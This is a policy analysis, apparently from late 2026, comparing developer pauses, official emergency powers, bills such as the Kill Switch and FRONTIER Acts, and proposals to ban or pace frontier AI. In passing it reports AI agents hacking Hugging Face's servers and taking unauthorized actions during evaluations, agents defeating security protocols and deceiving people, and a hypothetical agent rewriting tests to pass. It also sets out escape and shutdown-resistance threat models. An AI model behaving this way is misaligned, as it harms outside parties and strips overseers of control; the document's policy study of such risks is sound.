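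After that attack, OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened its network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter rules, while the company held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It restarted the largest of these on August 28.

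Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar choice that summer, when it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after its own agents took unauthorized actions. It also paused cybersecurity evaluations of those models. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, and it blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

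These pauses support one of the better arguments for developer control, that a company can stop the dangerous part of its work and continue the rest. An official would have struggled to tell a high-risk training environment from a harmless one, and might have had to choose between halting everything and halting nothing.

The pauses were also hard to see from outside. In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of its training was probably already on hold, but the company did not disclose this until the end of the month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic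 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also quotes the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who hoped companies would slow down next time before they lost control of anything.

In November, Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the decision. Delaying training is a stronger measure than delaying release, which is how some headlines described the decision. Anthropic is left to judge its own progress, since Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with that progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*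 (2026).

### Who pays for restraint

The main objection to developer control is that a company in a race is set back by its own caution, while everyone shares the benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In the example below, two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers, which are invented but have the structure of the dilemma, show how well one of them does.

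| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company gains one point by racing, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This can happen even when both are careful and well informed. Knowing more about the danger than any official does not help a company that expects its rival to continue.

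Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint can benefit a company. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract employees and customers until competitors copy them. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In the table, this would add a bonus for pausing to the top row. If the bonus exceeds one point, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

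The evidence from 2026 mildly supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within weeks of each other and publicized it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay. But these pauses lasted weeks, and much of the companies' work continued. A rise in the share price after a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year-long halt, during which a company could lose its lead and many of its customers. The bonus would have to grow with the length of the pause.

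Critics think the race has already changed Anthropic. On November 18, the day before the company's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite its dropped commitment to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

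The statement's criticism is that even the most careful company in the race can make it more dangerous. It does not show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, and the published frameworks suggest otherwise. Amodei concedes part of the criticism in the essay, published on November 30. He writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

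That last promise contains much less than the one Anthropic made in 2023. It includes a commitment to stop, but no threshold, test or required safeguard by which outsiders could judge when the company ought to change its mind. Amodei's larger claim, that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, may be true, but nobody can check it, and any leading developer could say the same about itself.

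Anthropic does not defend leaving the decision entirely to developers. Its scaling policy says that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and Amodei's essay outlines legislation to slow developers down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. The two companies had the best view of the evidence and could stop their own work, but they asked for help because neither could make the other stop.

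## The case for emergency powers held by officials

An official with emergency powers could order either OpenAI or Anthropic to stop. Supporters of such powers argue that companies should not decide alone, because a dangerous system mostly harms people outside the company that built it. On June 27, OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alarm. Two weeks later, its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision.

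The threat of lawsuits gives a company some reason to be careful, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $3 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its expected loss is at most $2 billion, so the release looks profitable to the developer. An official who counted everyone's losses would have good reason to stop it.

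Supporters also argue that government powers could reduce the pressure on developers to race. In the earlier example of two companies in a race, a government penalty of more than one point for racing would make pausing the better choice for both. But most of the emergency powers under discussion would stop a single developer after a particular finding, leaving its rivals free to continue. Such powers are better at protecting outsiders from one dangerous system than at slowing a race, which requires limits that apply to every large developer all the time.

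Supporters would rather give emergency powers over AI to officials than to companies because officials answer to the public. Voters can remove a president or a governor, Congress can question a cabinet secretary, and courts can overturn an unlawful order. A company's executives answer mainly to its owners. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused President Trump in November of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies.

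Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this argument. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, drugs and airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. He acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Anthropic had earlier concentrated on laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures, but Amodei thinks the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since made the risks clear enough for binding rules.

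The comparison with aviation is a persuasive argument for letting officials decide. Aircraft makers also compete, and they know their planes better than any official does, but the government can still ground a plane. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because aviation regulators can learn from decades of crash investigations, whereas Anthropic's own biological tests could not settle whether its models were dangerous. Emergency powers would therefore depend heavily on good outside testing, which Amodei's plan would make mandatory.

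### The proposals

Members of the House drew up two bills in July 2026. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model after a serious incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a danger that has not yet caused harm. It would also cover models still in development and models used only within a company. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported in November that an updated version would add civil penalties for near misses and an Office of AI Security. The other provisions described here come from the July text.

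Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a power to block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. In November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act that would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

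Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made three proposals in six months. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's June essay, would let the government block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three dangers worse. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require a federal judge to agree to any suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), which credits Politico with the first report.

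In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

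In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers, before training a large model, to have a way to shut it down fully, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the "kill switch" idea in September 2026 amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that worked to defeat their companies' security protocols.

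Recommendations based on that order followed on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing from training through deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have to develop verified procedures for carrying one out. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

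SB 27, a California bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in early December, goes beyond emergencies. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They support it and advised one of its co-sponsors. SB 27 deals with competition more directly than a shutdown power does, because its limits would apply to all very large developers without any finding of danger.

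In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). On December 8 he asked Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. The government would also test the most advanced models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). Under the proposal, private companies could not build AI designed to break encryption, or let AI improve itself autonomously with unlimited computing power. Smith suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory.

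Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers from rules they cannot meet. This is a serious gap in a plan that focuses on release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

The table compares the main proposals. A dash means that the announcement or news report gives no detail.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What can be stopped | Review | Penalty |
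|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Running a model, and access to it | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Development, deployment and internal use | Agency hearing first; court after a final order | Up to $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison if willful |
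| Anthropic and Amodei, June | The government, using outside tests | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Deployment, including models already released | Safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions | Fines tied to global revenue |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat of death or severe injury to over 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use | The judge must agree first | – |
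| Amodei, November | The government | Risky training | Training | – | – |
| California, November | The state | An emergency | Dangerous models; also a cap on AI that designs its successors | – | – |
| Microsoft, December | The US government | A frontier model it considers too dangerous | Release | – | – |

None of these proposals is law. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" standard is a matter of judgment and doesn't specify what evidence would meet it. A loose standard lets officials respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, but companies can't tell in advance what would bring an order, and a court has little to check the order against. A fixed number of deaths is a clearer standard, though an official acting before anyone dies must still estimate how many people would die.

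The FRONTIER Act would also take some power away from the government, because its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use other powers on that ground, such as the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June. Anthropic's draft has a similar clause. The FRONTIER Act's clause binds only federal officials, and the bill's limits on state law cover disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A California shutdown power might therefore survive the bill, though the state's plan for mandatory independent testing probably would not.

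### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to third parties through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. A developer that has spent billions on training but sells little would be exempt until the Secretary changed the definitions.

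Some of the bill's duties would apply before anything went wrong. Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version. These duties may be the most useful part of the bill. If OpenAI had had to demonstrate a working shutdown procedure, it might have been quicker to find the version of its prototype that it overlooked in July.

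The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which can take four forms. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three require no damage: interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a loss-of-control scenario.

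The bill defines that last scenario broadly, as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights. Read literally, the definition also covers a coding agent that rewrites a customer's test so that the agent's faulty program passes. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a popular model over one altered test. But the definition still leaves much to the Secretary's discretion.

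The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before finding that an incident has occurred, but can then issue an order immediately. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order remains in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of receiving it.

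The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, final orders lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on current facts, and the Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed. Without such limits, a stop that was right in July could continue into the next year because nobody had a duty to review it.

A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company just over the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, and the maximum fine is nearly 15 times that. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might choose to pay the fine while it fought the order. For the largest developers, the threat of a court order, which the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek, may therefore matter more than the fine.

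### The July incident as a test

The published text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's drafters could not have had that attack in mind, and the bill would have given the Secretary a poor basis for stopping the attack.

The first obstacle is time, because the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, and a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI's staff had recognized the June 27 alert as a covered incident, their report would have been due on July 12, the second day of the attack. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident, such as loss of control, has occurred. Under that deadline, the report would have been due by June 30, eleven days before the attack began.

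The Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers should be free to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown, but OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of any test. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't require this of "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the exclusion applied. Anthropic's models also attacked real organizations during evaluations, so the exclusion might have covered the most serious published cases of the year.

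Another problem is that the bill may not cover the prototype that did most of the damage. It covers companies through the technology they make available to third parties, and OpenAI had never offered the prototype to outsiders. The government might argue that OpenAI is covered because of its commercial models, and that the power then extends to everything the company runs. On a narrower reading, the bill does not cover a model that no customer can use, however dangerous it is.

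Even a valid order might not have covered everything OpenAI chose to stop. The bill lists stopping a model from running, removing users' access and shutting the system down, but it does not mention training. It says an order "may include" the listed actions, so officials could argue that others are allowed too. OpenAI halted both use and training of the prototype on July 25, but a less willing company could have kept training it while lawyers argued over the order's scope.

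The FRONTIER Act would have covered the right activities, since its orders can apply to development and internal use. An order also covers modified copies of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. However, to issue an order, the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. On June 30 the government would have known at most that some agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal download service. That would have justified questions and perhaps an inspection, but probably not an emergency order. The case for an order would have been stronger after July 13, when the agents had shown they could break into another company's production systems.

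Microsoft's proposed power to halt releases would not have helped against an unreleased prototype. The deployment power in Anthropic's June framework has the same weakness if "deployment" means offering a model to customers.

Congress could fix most of these problems without a new theory of regulation. It could limit the testing exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment, state that an order can stop training and internal use, and adopt the shorter reporting deadline. It could also create a lower trigger for limited orders, such as pausing one evaluation for a week. Pausing ExploitGym for a week would have disrupted OpenAI's work very little. Congress could reserve the $1 billion standard for shutting down a model that many people depend on.

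### An agency that acts at once or a judge who must agree

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the danger exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary's own department conducts the hearing.

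A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. During that time no court can review it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a final order follows, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. If the Secretary acted reasonably, a judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order.

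Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators who find an imminent threat must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department can then ask a judge of the same district court for a suspension, but it cannot impose one itself. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this check because the law would regulate the company and because it had to withdraw two models in June.

The argument for letting the agency act at once is that a needless halt does less harm than a late one. A company that stops needlessly for a few days loses money but can then resume. If a model copies its weights to computers around the world while lawyers prepare court filings, no later ruling can retrieve them. An agency can also employ people who tested the model before the emergency, whereas a judge may be seeing the technical evidence for the first time and would have to rely on experts chosen by each side.

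The argument for asking a judge first is that an agency that both makes the accusation and decides the case has little reason to doubt itself. An official who can stop a company's main product for 45 days without persuading anyone else may win concessions on unrelated matters just by threatening to do it. Later review does not give the company back the time, and perhaps the customers, it has lost. Asking a judge also need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side.

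Whether a judge should review emergency orders before they take effect depends on how fast harm grows and how often officials are wrong. Suppose officials seek ten orders, three of which are mistaken and would each cost a company $500 million. A judge who takes one day per order and rejects two of the three mistaken ones saves $1 billion. Review is worthwhile if a day's delay allows $100 million of harm in each of the seven justified cases, or $700 million in total, but not if it allows $200 million in each, or $1.4 billion in total.

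In the July incident, taking a day to get a judge's approval would have made little difference, because the government didn't know about the danger before the attack. But another case could move faster, so it would be unwise to require a judge's approval before every stop. Congress could let the Commerce Department stop a model for three days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would preserve most of the FRONTIER Act's speed, and a company would wait days, rather than up to six weeks, for an independent decision.

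## The case for stopping until safety is shown

An official or a judge can issue an emergency order only after somebody finds evidence of danger. Some researchers and politicians think this is too late for the most capable systems. They want development to stop first and resume only once somebody has shown that it is safe.

The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it was after Anthropic's inconclusive biological tests. An official with an emergency power would have lacked grounds to use it, so Anthropic's models would have stayed in use. If Anthropic had first had to show that the models were safe, they would have stayed on hold. Drug regulators already apply this rule to new medicines, which a company cannot sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective.

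### Why waiting for an incident may be too late

The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could get out of its enclosure and prevent people from shutting it down.
2. Nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first with this ability.
3. An official who must wait for an incident cannot act until that model has caused one.
4. If people cannot regain control afterward, they get no chance to learn from the mistake.

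The stop therefore has to come before anyone trains such a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes this case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The paper adds that delay makes a stop harder because AI chips spread to more places and, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

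The argument does not require catastrophe to be likely. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and no government would accept anything close to that risk from a nuclear plant. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but a much lower risk would still justify great caution.

The fourth step is easier to dispute. The AI agents that broke out in 2026 did limited damage, and people stopped them. People who expect more such failures before a fatal one can hope to learn from each. Supporters of a stop can reply that the evaluation continued after the June alarm at OpenAI.

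It is also unclear how anyone could show that a superintelligence is safe while building one is banned. A drug company can start by testing a drug on a few volunteers, but the first test of a superintelligence may itself be the dangerous step. Scher and colleagues would look for a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions) and a consensus among experts that the methods work. That evidence would have to come from weaker systems, so some doubt would remain about the first stronger one.

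Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that set a condition rather than a time limit. It called for superintelligence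 not to be developed until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targeted AI data centers instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026, S. 4214), which Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading them. The bill's definition includes any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts and the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

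The moratorium would continue until Congress passed a set of laws and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the companies' wealth, protect households from higher electricity bills, and give local communities a veto over new data centers. Even proof that AI was safe would therefore not end the moratorium if Congress had not passed a law to prevent job losses.

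The moratorium would also be a blunt way to stop dangerous training. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers, and could move chips from serving customers to research. The bill limits how fast total computing power can grow, which would slow the largest future training runs but not prevent a large run next month.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

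The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

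The burden of proof would therefore fall on companies mainly after the pause, when they sought approval. The pause would last until an agency was ready, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it early with weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would not expire. If researchers found convincing evidence that they could build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could act on that evidence.

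The sponsors justify the bill partly by pointing to the companies' own broken or untested promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, recalls that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to back up those promises. The accusation goes too far, because by then OpenAI had halted its research prototype and slowed work on Astra. But OpenAI also chose when to resume, and the sponsors want to change that.

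Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, but says it has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

### Would the ban cover models already in use?

Critics can object that a ban on superintelligence might cover products that people already use. Sanders and Casar's first definition invited this objection. Their one-page summary from September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

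OpenAI released Astra that same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. If Brockman was right, the first definition would have banned Astra on the day it was released, and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

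The sponsors can reply that they have since narrowed the definition, which used to include systems that only matched human performance. In the bill they introduced, a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

This helps, but the answer still depends on whom the system must beat and how officials count tasks. A model might beat the average adult at most written tests and still lose to specialists. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in July that leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If Zhao is right, even the strictest reading of the new definition may soon cover commercial models.

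Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Agents have already tried to deceive people, as in AISI's July exercise, so a literal ban would cover some existing models. Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign the department should watch for, which would be a more workable rule.

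People who think today's models are too dangerous may welcome a broad ban. Anyone who wants to stop only superintelligence would need Congress to specify which tests a system must pass, and which people it must outperform, before the ban applies to it.

### An agreement based on computing power

MIRI's proposed international agreement avoids relying on the definition by limiting the computing power used for training. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in nearly all other countries. The table shows the agreement's computing limits and how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach them if each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

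| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | About two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than four years |

No one could keep more than 16 such chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster of that size could pass the lower limit in two weeks but would take four years to reach the upper one.

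These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. The Sanders and Casar pause would start at 10²⁵, so it would not cover a new model trained with that much computation. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models but not train another on that scale.

A limit on computing power weakens as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in about two years. A single advance can also bring a large drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

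The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the limit last. Their reasoning is sound if the trend continues. A halt that restricts research would also affect universities much more than a rule about data centers or product releases would.

The halt could last decades. Besides the evidence on alignment, Scher and colleagues suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry the work forward. Their proposed agreement would also require inspectors to find and monitor the world's AI chips. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

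### What a long delay would cost

A halt would also delay useful discoveries. If it postponed a cure for a common disease by five years, people would die who would otherwise have been cured. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among their plan's drawbacks.

Supporters reply that most AI would continue. Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all systems, and is hopeful about medical breakthroughs. MIRI's agreement would keep today's models in use and make exceptions for AI with a specific use, such as driving a car. This would preserve the benefits of a program that reads X-rays, but not those of a more capable general model that could help in many fields at once. Nobody knows how large the general model's benefits would be.

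If a ten-year halt delays AI that would have prevented one million deaths a year, the delay leads to 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt saves more lives than are lost if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or an eighth of a percentage point. If the AI would have prevented 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths, the halt must lower the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points.

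Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent and expects a halt to remove most of it should accept even the second delay, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should reject that delay, at least if they count only people alive today. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

### Pacing instead of stopping

A milder proposal is to control how fast AI advances. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as slowing AI down when it threatens to overwhelm institutions and speeding it up when they can cope. Leicht prefers this to a pause, after which work might resume in worse conditions, but points out that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

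In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees asked only for an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down now.

This allowed people with quite different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

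About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four options for the United States. The first is a stopgap pause on improving frontier models. The government could then either set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or restrict which models may help with AI research. The fourth option is to limit the risk each company may create.

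The minimum shares might be 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Outside auditors would check how each company used its chips. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so if it used that share to make its models more capable, it would be giving its methods to its rivals. The auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project improved safety.

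The project refined this idea in November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on making its models more capable. A 15 percent cap would cut that by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, the amount available for this research would stay about 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The cap would cause a one-time delay, after which research would again grow as fast as before, unless the government kept lowering the cap.

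Larsen and Dean themselves give a similar rough estimate, that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive progress they expect from automated AI research by about a year. They say this is most likely insufficient, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

Safety research might not need to come at the expense of other research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes the extra computing power for safety research from its customers, mostly early on, and develops new capabilities on the same schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best did at most one percentage point better. But the model assumes that more computing power reliably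 produces useful safety knowledge, and MIRI's case for a long halt rests on doubting that assumption.

The second mechanism is a waiting period. Companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Suppose each model takes three months to train and can help build the next as soon as it is ready. The company would then go through eight generations in two years. A nine-month wait would lengthen each generation to twelve months, so the company would go through only two. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working during the wait.

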